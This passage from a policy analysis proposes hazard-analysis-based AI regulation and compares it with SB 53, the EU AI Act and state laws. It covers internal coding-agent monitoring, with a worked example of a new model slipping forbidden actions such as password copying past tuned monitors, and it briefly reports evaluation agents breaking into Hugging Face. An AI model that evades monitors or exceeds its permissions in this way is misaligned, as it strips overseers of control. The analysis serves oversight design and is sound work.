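| Provision | What the company would do | Precedent | Nearest existing duty for AI |
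|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System and duty holder | File a description of the system and accept responsibility for it | British offshore installations | SB 53 applies to large developers and their frontier models |
| 2. Operating limits | State the conditions in which the system may run | Automated vehicles | SB 53: list intended uses and restrictions of released models |
| 3. Losses and tolerable risk | Show that the system stays within public limits | Aviation's target for catastrophic failures | SB 53 defines a catastrophe but not how unlikely it must be |
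| 4. Hazard analysis | File an analysis made by a recognised method | US chemical plants | SB 53: describe how the company assesses risk from internal use |
| 5. Owners | Name who is responsible for each safety constraint | Officers' duties under British offshore rules | EU code: divide responsibility for risk |
| 6. Safety case | Obtain an independent review before operating | British offshore installations | EU code: report to the AI Office before release |
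| 7. Changes | Repeat the analysis when the system changes | US chemical plants | SB 53: review the framework every year |
| 8. Measurements | Record how well the controls work in use | Yearly safety data from automated vehicles | SB 53: quarterly summary of any internal-use assessment |
| 9. Incidents | Investigate accidents and near misses | US chemical plants | EU code: root cause analysis |
| 10. Restriction | Give someone the power to stop the system, and obey a regulator's order | The FAA's power to ground aircraft | European Commission's power to recall models |

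### The system and its limits

The company would first describe the system, which for the coding agent consists of the model, its tools and permissions, the software that monitors it, the engineers who give it work, the people who review its code, and whoever writes its access rules. Carlucci and colleagues had to piece together their description from public documents. The new law would assign this task to the company, which has the information.

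A company might leave an awkward activity out of the description. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents, for example, did not cover the evaluations whose agents broke into Hugging Face. The law would therefore need to require that every agent able to change the company's software, safeguards or other models belong to a filed system, as well as every agent the company tests for hacking ability.

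The description would also set operating limits, such as which code the agent may change, which commands it may run and how long it may work unattended. If ten reviewers can each properly read 25 changes a day, the agent's daily limit would be 250. SB 53 does not tie the amount of work an agent does to the number of people checking it.

### Losses and tolerable risk

A public body would list the losses to be prevented, including deaths among the public, which a company's own list can omit. It would also set the tolerable risk, which companies have mostly not done. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe"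 with no measurable condition. Some of the researchers had helped write the standard they used. They also scored published commitments rather than practice, though a regulator has only the published commitments to enforce.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that under SB 53, a company could state in its published framework that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A public limit would prevent companies from doing this.

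Setting the limit is difficult because nobody has data on the worst losses. The regulator could set a maximum rate for events that happen often enough to measure, such as an agent deleting files without permission. For loss of control, it could instead set conditions on the safeguards, such as a rule, adapted from the one for commercial aircraft, that no single mistake by a person or the agent may lead to an irreversible loss. Setting such a condition still means judging the risk without knowing its probability, but a public body would make that judgement openly and could revise it.

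### Hazard analysis and named owners

The company would file the results of its analysis: the control structure, the unsafe control actions, the scenarios that could cause them and the resulting safety constraints. A regulator could refer to the STPA standard for all industries that SAE International, an engineering standards body, published in March 2025. But the law should accept several methods, as the rules for chemical plants and vehicles do, because practitioners are still adapting them to AI and it is too early to prescribe one. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, had to override FRAM's assumption that technology varies little in how it performs, because AI agents vary a good deal.

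The law would require each constraint to have a named owner, the information that person needs, and a deputy to act in their absence. The public version could name the role, and the regulator's copy could name the person. Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner in the published record for four duties, and Stelling and colleagues found a similar pattern. The median company scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. This may be the easiest of the ten provisions to meet, since a company that manages these risks should already know who is responsible for what.

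Hazard analysis could take money and skilled people away from model tests, which catch dangers that a control structure will not reveal, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. The law should therefore require tests of dangerous capabilities as a separate duty, so that a company cannot substitute one for the other. Hazard analysis also depends on these tests. One of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints is that safeguards must always match or exceed the capabilities of the model in use, and a company can't check that without measuring the capabilities. Developers would still have to staff both duties from the same limited pool of experts, which would strain those with small safety teams.

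### Review before the system operates

The company would combine the analysis, the test results and the operating limits into a safety case. Independent reviewers would have to accept the safety case before the system could operate. Illinois's audits, by contrast, assess past compliance.

#### Cost and delay

An oil platform operates for decades, but a developer may replace the model in its agent several times a year. If each review took three months, the developer would spend most of its time waiting. A better design would have reviewers approve a range of conditions instead of one model. The safety case could cover any model up to a stated level of capability, with stated permissions and workload. The developer could make changes within that range after its own checks, and return to the reviewers only for changes outside it. It should be free to install an urgent security fix first and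 report it afterwards.

The amount of review work depends mostly on how many systems the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms at the frontier. If ten firms each had four systems that needed a safety case, and each review took one person six months, the work would total 240 person-months a year, or 20 full-time reviewers. These figures are assumptions, and a difficult case could take far longer, but review seems manageable if the law covers only the developers' own operations. Covering every customer's system would multiply the work many times.

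#### Too few qualified reviewers

Finding even 20 people could be hard, because they would need to understand both safety engineering and frontier AI. Legislators have already faced this problem. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended an earlier version of SB 53 to require annual audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted version has no audit requirement. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, which leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

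In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", like the American body that supervises public companies' accountants. They define four levels of assurance and say the two highest are not yet feasible. A hazard-analysis law would also have to start small, perhaps with agents that can alter the company's own safeguards, because a mistake there could disable the means of correcting it.

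#### Paper compliance

A company can file a complete analysis and learn nothing from it, as the Nimrod's safety case showed. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that, before the Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear industry combined formal compliance with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

No wording of the law can prevent this, but reviewers can make it harder by testing the claims they read. If the safety case says staff can stop the agent within ten minutes, the reviewers can trigger an alert without warning and time the response. A polished document would not help the company pass. However, these drills only test scenarios someone has already thought of, and staff may react faster if they have come to expect them.

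### Changes and measurements

The company would repeat the relevant part of its analysis whenever it changed something the safety case relied on. Obvious triggers are a new model, new tools and wider permissions. The law should also cover staff cuts and the gradual drift in controls that Carlucci and colleagues described, because each step may look too small to need a review at the time.

To notice such changes, the company would have to measure its controls continuously. Kierans and colleagues cite Rismani and others, who found that tools such as STPA reveal hazards in machine learning but need continuous monitoring after deployment to remain workable. Carlucci and colleagues suggest the indicators in the table's first column. The other columns are an inference about how to calculate and divide them.

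| Indicator | Calculation | What the public would see | What the auditor would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | Share of all agent activity that the monitors examine | Percentage each quarter | Which activity the monitors missed, and why |
| Alert-to-intervention time | Time from an alert to a pause or other action | Median and slowest cases | A log of every alert |
| Review load | Changes submitted, divided by the number reviewers can read properly | Company-wide ratio | Ratio for each team |
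| Review quality | Share of known defects that reviewers catch in a sample | Percentage | The samples and the results |
| Exceptions | Number and age of exceptions to access and isolation rules | Total and average age | The full list |

Companies already collect some of this. According to documents that Carlucci and colleagues compiled, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes before review. It had about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months. Anthropic said people reviewed roughly 30 summaries of agent activity a week.

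These numbers can also be misleading. OpenAI's 99.9% was a share of coding traffic, so it excluded the hacking evaluations. A law would have to require that the percentage be calculated from all agent activity in the filed systems. It would also have to require reporting of the slowest response times, since the median could be five minutes even if one alert went unanswered all weekend.

#### Two tiers of disclosure

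A full list of exceptions or gaps in monitoring would help an attacker, including an AI agent that could read it. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend that the developer publish aggregate or redacted indicators in its safety reports and give the full operating data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contractor.

Illinois has already enacted something similar for documents. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets auditors see unredacted material, but the developer can require them to read it on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted report. The state's own right of access is also to a redacted report, so a private auditor could know about a weakness that the regulator does not.

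A hazard-analysis law should let the auditor tell the regulator in confidence when a safety constraint has failed. Outsiders still could not check the auditor's work, which is a reason to supervise the auditors.

### Incidents and the power to stop

SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. A hazard-analysis law would also require the company to find out which constraint failed, whether whoever was responsible for it had the right information, and whether the analysis had foreseen the scenario. It would cover near misses, but OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts work out to about 200 a month, too many to investigate thoroughly. A practical threshold for investigation would be any breach of a safety constraint, whether or not it caused harm.

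The company would also have to name someone who can restrict or stop a deployed AI system without asking permission, because Carlucci and colleagues found nobody with that power in the published documents. One of their constraints requires the company to detect when a model has outgrown its safeguards, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can handle.

The regulator would need a similar power over companies that don't act. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 has no emergency mechanism and does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. However, a company's framework may promise to remedy such a risk, and that promise binds the company until it publishes a new version.

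### Replacing the model in a coding agent

Suppose a large developer replaces the model in its internal coding agent. The old agent submitted 200 changes a day, within the reviewers' capacity of 250. The new one submits 600. To test its monitoring, the company stages forbidden actions, such as attempts to copy passwords. The monitors catch 90% of these with the old model but only 60% with the new one, because the company tuned the monitors to the old model's behavior.

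Assume that both models attempt something forbidden in one change out of 1,000. A test of the models would show no difference between them. In use, the number of forbidden actions that escape the monitors each day is the number of changes times the rate of attempts times the share the monitors miss:

- old model: 200 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.02 a day, or one every 50 days
- new model: 600 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.24 a day, or about one every four days

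The risk has risen twelvefold even though the new model behaves no worse per change. Human reviewers might catch some of these actions, but they now have more than twice as many changes to review as they can read properly.

The table compares the duties under SB 53 with those under the proposed law. The text of SB 53 is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Everything in the last column is inference.

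| Question | SB 53 | Basis for the reading of SB 53 | Hazard-analysis law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company publish a report? | No, if only its own staff use the agent | Text: "deploy" means making a model available to a third party | Yes, the usual quarterly indicators |
| Must it review its safeguards first? | Only as its framework provides | Inference: frameworks must cover extensive internal use, but the Act does not define "extensively" | Yes, because 600 changes exceed the limit of 250 |
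| When does the state find out? | Up to about three months later, if the company has assessed the risk | Text, assuming the standard schedule | Before the change, through a revised safety case |
| What if training the new model took less than 10²⁶ operations? | The internal-use duties probably do not apply to it | Inference from the definition of "frontier model" | The duties are the same |
| What if a forbidden action gets through but harms nobody? | Usually no report | Inference: it would count only if the model deceived the company in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk | An investigation, if it breached a constraint |

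Under SB 53, a careful company might do everything that a law built on hazard analysis would require. If its framework promised a full review of every new model, that promise would be enforceable. But SB 53 would also allow a less careful company to replace a model without any review.

Under the new law, the company could use the new model at once within the old limit of 250 changes a day, but the monitors would miss 40% of forbidden actions, which works out to about one missed action every ten days. To get close to the old level of risk, the company would have to retune the monitors. If they caught 90% again, they would miss one every 40 days. Until then, the owner of the monitoring constraint could keep the agent away from passwords and sensitive systems. To use all 600 changes, the company would need more reviewers or better automatic checks, and a revised safety case.

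The new law would therefore delay a tool that may be better in every other respect. If the new model wrote more secure code, the delay could leave weaknesses in the company's software for longer. The calculation also depends on how often each model attempts forbidden actions, which the company may not know. If the new model attempted them a twelfth as often as the old one, the risk would be unchanged. The company should present evidence of these rates in its safety case.

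### Audits, certificates and company-level rules

Three other remedies would deal with part of this case. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company from one component, and want independent auditors to examine all of it, including internal use, information security and the way managers make safety decisions. Their audits would cover some harms that an analysis of a coding agent would miss, such as addiction to AI. They also propose that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, and that major changes trigger a new review, because an annual audit might not reach the new model for months.

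Auditors could find that the monitors now miss 40% of forbidden actions, but they would need a basis for calling that too many. The constraints from a hazard analysis would provide one, so audits and hazard analysis are better understood as parts of the same system than as competitors.

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate with a pass mark that anyone can check by repeating the test, which hazard analysis lacks. A material update would require a new certificate. To cover varied conditions, they suggest multiplying the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, then adding the results. In automatic braking, for example, engineers would treat glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise separately. They describe how to certify such a system but did not certify a real one.

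In the coding case, the method would suit the monitors better than the agent. Levy and Perl rely on a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate how many random samples a test needs. To be confident at level 1 − α that the true failure rate is no more than t above the measured one, testers need

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

For 99% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, the certificate requires about 23,000 samples, which a company could stage automatically. For a margin of one in a billion, the aviation figure that Levy and Perl use, it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take some 73,000 years at a million samples a second. The certificate is therefore practical for measuring a control that fails fairly often, but not for showing directly that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

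Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law regulate companies instead of models or uses. Their sample trigger is spending over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that models change too quickly for a threshold based on computing power, citing OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics. A company-level trigger would close the gap shown in the table for a replacement model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. It would also cover risks from models working together, such as a capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge and a weaker model that has it.

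They compare AI developers to banks, which can become dangerous overnight when their processes fail, whereas a medicine already on sale does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does. They also say that safety is often best understood as a property of systems and processes, which is close to the safety engineers' view. They deliberately leave open what a regulated company should have to do, but hazard analysis could supply those requirements.

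Their criticism of rules on uses is also a reason for caution about extending hazard analysis to every customer. They argue that a 2025 Texas bill could have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

### What existing laws could absorb

Several of the ten provisions could enter practice without a new statute. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and agreed industry best practices. If a standards body published a version of STPA for AI agents, with named owners and operating indicators, large developers would have to explain how they approached it. They could decline to adopt it, but their refusal would be visible.

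A published standard for hazard analysis could also matter in court. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly had none. A radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. If a developer ignored the standard and its agent then caused harm, the victims' lawyers could make a similar argument. Its success would depend on how cheap and well established the analysis was by then.

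New York offers a more direct route because RAISE gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad and notes that the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The Act already requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle governance and internal use. A rule could require that description to include the owner of each control, the person who can restrict a model, and the indicators in the table. Requiring a full hazard analysis would be easier to challenge, since a duty to describe an approach is not obviously a duty to adopt a particular one.

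Illinois may offer the best opportunity. From 2028, each audit report must contain a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its duties. An auditor could reasonably ask who owns each control, whether that person can stop an agent, and how long stopping one took the last time. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but the standards for assessing frontier developers are still at an early stage, so the people who write them during 2027 will largely decide how thorough the first audits are. An auditor could recommend hazard analysis as a way to improve compliance, but could not fail a company for lacking one.

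Federal action could remove any of these routes. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Companies, insurers and customers could still use technical standards voluntarily if a state law no longer applied.

Public limits on risk, review before operation and a regulator's power to stop a system would need new legislation, and legislators have already backed away from milder requirements. California dropped audits from SB 53. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amended text from the New York State Senate includes transparency and reporting duties but neither of those requirements.

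## How duties could be divided between model developers and deployers

Unlike a developer's internal coding agent, most AI products involve several companies. For example, a developer sells access to a general-purpose model, a software firm builds a triage tool with it, and a hospital uses the tool to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished system. The model may be part of thousands of such systems, and the developer cannot analyse uses it doesn't know about. This is the hardest practical objection to basing AI law on hazard analysis.

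### Who can assess what

In McDermid and colleagues' terms, the developer handles upstream safety, which concerns the model, and the hospital handles downstream safety, which concerns one use of it. Most safety regulators work downstream. A health regulator understands what a delayed diagnosis does to a patient, and a maritime authority understands how ships run aground. McDermid and colleagues point out that these bodies lack the powers and capacity to assess general-purpose models. A maritime authority can inspect a ship, for example, but may have no right to see a developer's test results and few staff who could interpret them.

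Giving every sector regulator those powers would be wasteful, since dozens of them might ask the same few developers the same questions. McDermid and colleagues propose that national AI regulators handle the risks that cut across sectors. Sector regulators could then concentrate on how models are used, but someone would still have to give them information about the model.

### How car makers use parts designed for no particular car

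Car makers have a procedure for a similar problem. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, recognises the "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into. Microcontrollers and communications software are typical examples. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012) covers the idea in a part of the standard that gives guidance and sets no requirements of its own. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry association, explains how the procedure works for software:

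1. The supplier assumes what safety requirements a vehicle will place on the part, and chooses an integrity level for it.
2. It builds the part and gathers evidence that it meets those requirements.
3. It writes a safety manual listing the "assumptions of use", which are the conditions the vehicle must satisfy for the evidence to hold.
4. The car maker analyses its own vehicle and checks that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that the vehicle satisfies every assumption.
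5. If something doesn't match, the car maker adds protection or rejects the part.

One of ZVEI's examples is a steering lock that must engage only when the car is stationary. If the software wrongly reads the speed as zero, the steering could lock on a motorway. The software must therefore accept a reading of zero only after checking that the message arrived intact, and the speed signal must meet the highest integrity level. Suppose the car maker had bought this software from a supplier whose manual stated that the signal must meet that level, and then connected it to a cheaper sensor that did not. The software would be unchanged, but the supplier's evidence would no longer show that the lock was safe.

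The duty to check therefore falls on the company that knows the vehicle. The chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, for example, requires the company that builds a chip into a system to verify and fulfil all the assumptions.

This procedure fits general-purpose models imperfectly. A car part has a narrow function that its supplier has verified to a stated integrity level. Developers of general-purpose models cannot offer that assurance, so they can only report the weaknesses they have measured.

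The model also comes with abilities that the buyer doesn't need. ISO 26262 allows unneeded functions in a car part if the car maker can assure that they stay switched off. Nobody can reliably switch off a language model's ability to recommend a drug dose, but the software firm can use another of the car makers' methods and control how the rest of the system interacts with the model. Its triage tool could send the model only the patient's notes and accept only one of five urgency categories in return. This would prevent the tool from passing on a recommended dose, although the model could still choose the wrong category.

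### What a developer would pass on

McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers could pass on classes of deviation, meaning general ways a model's output can depart from what it should be. Downstream analysts would use these in their own hazard analyses. Car software engineers already use guide words such as "too late", "too high" and "not at all" for this purpose. For a language model, the classes might include leaving out a relevant fact, inventing one, or accepting a user's mistaken premise.

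Suppose the developer's tests show that the model omits an important detail from one in 200 summaries when a patient's notes exceed 20 pages. If the hospital treats 30 emergency patients a day with notes that long, it should expect about one such omission a week. A missing allergy could kill a patient, so the software firm could copy allergies from the medical record to the nurse's screen without passing them through the model. The hospital should also test the tool on its own past cases, because its notes may differ from those in the developer's tests.

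A shipping company would use the same information differently. In one example from McDermid and colleagues, a language model plans voyages for autonomous vessels. The model could omit a sandbank or a temporary closure. Ordinary software can compare every leg of the route with official charts and notices, and an officer on shore can approve the plan before departure. That approval matters more than it would for a crewed ship, whose captain might notice the error on the way.

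The table lists how each company could use the developer's information. These uses are inferences, and the last column is an interpretation of the EU's documentation rules.

| Information | Hospital's use | Shipping company's use | On the EU's list for downstream firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure types and rates | Keep allergies out of the model's hands | Check routes against charts | No |
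| Limits of what the developer tested | Send notes in untested languages to a nurse | Plan routes in untested waters by hand | Partly: intended uses and maximum input size |
| Notice of changes | Rerun old cases before switching versions | Switch only when the ship is in port | Only updated documents |
| Incidents at other customers | Look for the same fault in its own records | Add the fault to its route checks | No |

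Notice of a change is of little use if the developer withdraws the old version the same day, so the developer would also have to keep that version running long enough for customers to finish their checks. Doing so would use the developer's computing power and could delay a security fix, though a law could make an exception for urgent fixes.

Developers could misuse a duty to state assumptions by simply writing that nobody will rely on the model for medical decisions, which would move the whole risk to the hospital. Dobbe warns about this kind of shift in responsibility. Once developers know that a model malfunctions in a certain way, they can foresee the harm, even if an ordinary user could never have spotted it. A regulator could therefore refuse to count a general disclaimer as an assumption of use if the developer also markets the model to hospitals.

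Stated limits can also give false confidence. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that people describe a system's operating limits in human terms, such as rain or fog, while a machine-learning model responds to patterns in numbers. Their example is an image model that mistook street art on a building for a bus, though a human would not think to list murals among the difficult conditions. They propose probing the model to find where it works and using the results in the safety analysis, but are unsure how feasible this is. Their examples come from driving, but the hospital has the same problem if the model misreads an abbreviation that any nurse would understand.

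### What the EU already requires

The EU has the most developed rules on what developers must tell the firms that build on their models. *Article 53* of the AI Act requires developers to give those firms documentation that provides a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which are mostly descriptive. They include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, the formats it accepts, its licence, and the sources of its training data. The list does not include test results or known kinds of failure.

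The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's code of practice specifies who receives which information about a model. Firms building on the model learn its intended uses, the types of system it can go into and the range within which its size falls. The developer gives its reasons for the main design choices in training, and its methods for detecting bias in the data, only to the authorities and only on request. Some of that would interest a safety engineer, but analysts at a hospital using the model would get more from a list of its typical mistakes, which the form doesn't require.

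The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) partly fills the gap. Signatories promise to answer, normally within 14 days, when a downstream firm asks for further information it needs to understand a model's limitations. The maker of the triage tool could ask how often the model omits details from long notes, but the developer could reply that the rate is a trade secret or that it has never measured it. The promises cover only firms that build AI systems, so a hospital that buys a finished tool would have to rely on its vendor to ask.

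For high-risk systems, *Article 25* of the Act also requires system providers and their suppliers to agree on sharing the information and help needed for compliance. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the agreement must be in writing. This is the closest the Act comes to a car supplier's safety manual, but the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The paper also notes that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. The triage firm might reach the model through a cloud company that adds its own filters, and each company in the chain could assume that another had passed on a warning.

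### One model behind thousands of systems

Even a perfect exchange of information between one developer and one hospital would not reveal the risk of a common-cause failure, which arises only when many organisations depend on the same model and affects all of them together.

If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance every year that a fault in their model disables triage for a day, an average of 10 lose triage each year, whether they use the same model or different ones. If their models are different and unrelated, the failures usually happen on different days, and neighbouring hospitals can take some of the patients. If they all use the same model, all 1,000 lose triage at once in about one year out of 100, and no neighbouring hospital can take the patients.

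A hospital analysing its own system would find a 1% risk in both cases, and would have to know what its neighbours had bought to see the difference. If one vendor supplies its triage tool and another the software that checks prescriptions, the hospital might not even know that the two products share a model. The EU's form requires a developer to tell downstream firms if its model is a modified version of someone else's, which would help the vendors trace a shared origin. The hospital would still have to collect that information from each vendor and compare it.

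A single hospital is also unlikely to detect rare faults. Suppose the shared model makes a particular fatal mistake once in 5 million cases and each hospital handles 100,000 cases a year. A hospital would see the mistake about once in 50 years and would probably blame a tired nurse. Across all 1,000 hospitals, the mistake would occur about 20 times a year, often enough for someone with all the reports to find the pattern.

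The developer could collect some of these reports, but it doesn't know which hospitals rely on one another in an emergency. It may also be reluctant to publicise a fault in its own product. A national AI regulator is better placed to combine incident reports from different sectors and to keep a record of which essential services depend on which models. For this to work, every report would have to name the model and its version, which a hospital can do only if its vendor discloses them.

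### Avoiding the model or guarding it

For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe recommends avoiding general-purpose AI and building simpler models or other solutions. The argument draws on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. A bridge designer is limited by the strength of steel, but software has no such physical limit, so designers keep adding functions until nobody fully understands what the software should do. Buying the software from outside makes this worse because it separates the programmers from the people who know the setting where it will be used. A company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model has both problems.

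A hospital following this advice might use a small model that calculates an urgency score from ten measurements, such as pulse and temperature. Engineers could test it across the whole range of each measurement, and nurses could learn when to distrust it. But it could not read a note that the patient fainted twice that morning. Whether the simpler tool is safer depends on how often such details matter and how often the general-purpose model gets them wrong. Dobbe doesn't propose banning general-purpose models from safety-critical roles, but a law could make simpler models the default and require a company that uses a general-purpose model in such a role to explain why a simpler one would not do.

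McDermid and Habli's colleagues at York have looked for a way to keep the general model but place the assurance outside it. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) announces their work on guardrails, a broader term for controls like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby favour. It suggests that the usual idea of guardrails is too simple and that safety engineering could supply more specific and detailed controls.

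*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a 2026 paper, describes what such a design might look like in robotics, with the guardrail separate from the robot's main software. One layer monitors the robot's perception, planning and control through its own channels. Another can block a bad decision or stop a dangerous movement, and the main software cannot bypass it. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a drug pump that enforces its own dose limit regardless of what the AI recommends.

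Guardrails make it easier to divide duties because the firm that builds the system can design and test a guardrail, such as a limit on a pump, without information from the model's developer. They work less well when nobody can state the danger as a rule. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) finds that the guardrails now common in industry reduce risk but rarely guarantee safety, and that most lack any proof of which cases they cover. According to *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026), a robot that does many different jobs may need guardrails that are "safety generalists" too. If the robot instead asks a person whenever it is unsure, it can overwhelm the people it asks.

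Guardrails are therefore easiest to assure for narrow tasks, which are also the tasks where Dobbe's simpler models are most likely to be good enough. For broad tasks, the guardrail will often be another AI model, with the shared limitations that McDermid and colleagues warn about. Suppose the main model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of cases and the guard catches 95% of dangerous answers in its own tests. If their mistakes are unrelated, one case in 2,000 gets through. Now suppose the two models learned from similar data, and 30% of the main model's dangerous answers come from a blind spot they share, where the guard catches nothing. The share that gets through is

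0.01 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.00335, or about one case in 300

That is nearly seven times as many. Making the guard perfect outside the blind spot would barely help, since one case in 333 would still get through. The system builder can find out how large the blind spot is by testing the guard on dangerous answers the main model has given, though the builder's testers may miss some of the same mistakes. A developer could help by telling customers what data the two models have in common.

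### When no supplier stands behind the model

Some duties have to stay with the developer however deployers use the model, including testing for dangers that come with the model, such as help with building a weapon. Only the developer can repair a fault in the model for all its customers at once.

Dividing duties in this way assumes a continuing relationship between the developer and its customers. Developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download have no such relationship. The table shows who might hold each duty in the two cases.

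| Duty | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangers no deployer controls | Developer, before release and before major updates | Developer, before publication |
| State known failures and assumptions of use | Developer, throughout the model's life | Developer, at publication |
| Check the assumptions against the real use | Firm that builds the system, with the deployer | The same |
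| Warn users about new faults | Developer | Nobody, unless a company offers support |
| Withdraw a faulty version | Developer | Each deployer, for its own copy |
| Combine incident reports | National AI regulator | The same, if reports name the model |

Published weights have some advantages for a safety-critical user. The hospital's version changes only when the hospital changes it. Engineers can also examine the model directly, which would help with the probing that Ryan and McDermid propose. But 1,000 hospitals using one published model still share its weaknesses, and a developer that finds a fault may not know which hospitals use the model.

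EU law requires the least of developers who release models under a free and open-source licence. The code's documentation duties do not apply to these models if they meet the Act's conditions, unless they carry systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The open-source exception in *Article 25* does not help these developers, because it covers only tools and components other than general-purpose models. The documentation exemption is reasonable, because a volunteer who gives away a small model can't be expected to support every hospital that downloads it.

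It can also leave a gap when another company modifies the model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's briefing, Commission guidance from July 2025 limits when a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider. Under the code, a company that does become the provider this way has to document only its own changes. If the original developer was exempt, nobody has to document the rest of the model.

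Under the car industry's approach to ordinary hazards, if no supplier has stated its assumptions, the company building the system has to do the missing work itself, add enough protection to make the gaps harmless, or choose another part. A large hospital group might manage this, but a pharmacy chain probably could not. A commercial firm could sell support for an open model and accept a supplier's duties, including warning about new faults. A regulator could require such support before anyone uses an open model in a safety-critical role. This would add a cost to using a free model, but only where a mistake could kill someone.

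Duties placed on deployers won't restrain someone who downloads a model's weights to remove the safeguards, because that person has no licence to revoke and will not report incidents. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its published model can warn the public but can't recall the copies, so any legal duty to look for such abilities has to take effect before publication.
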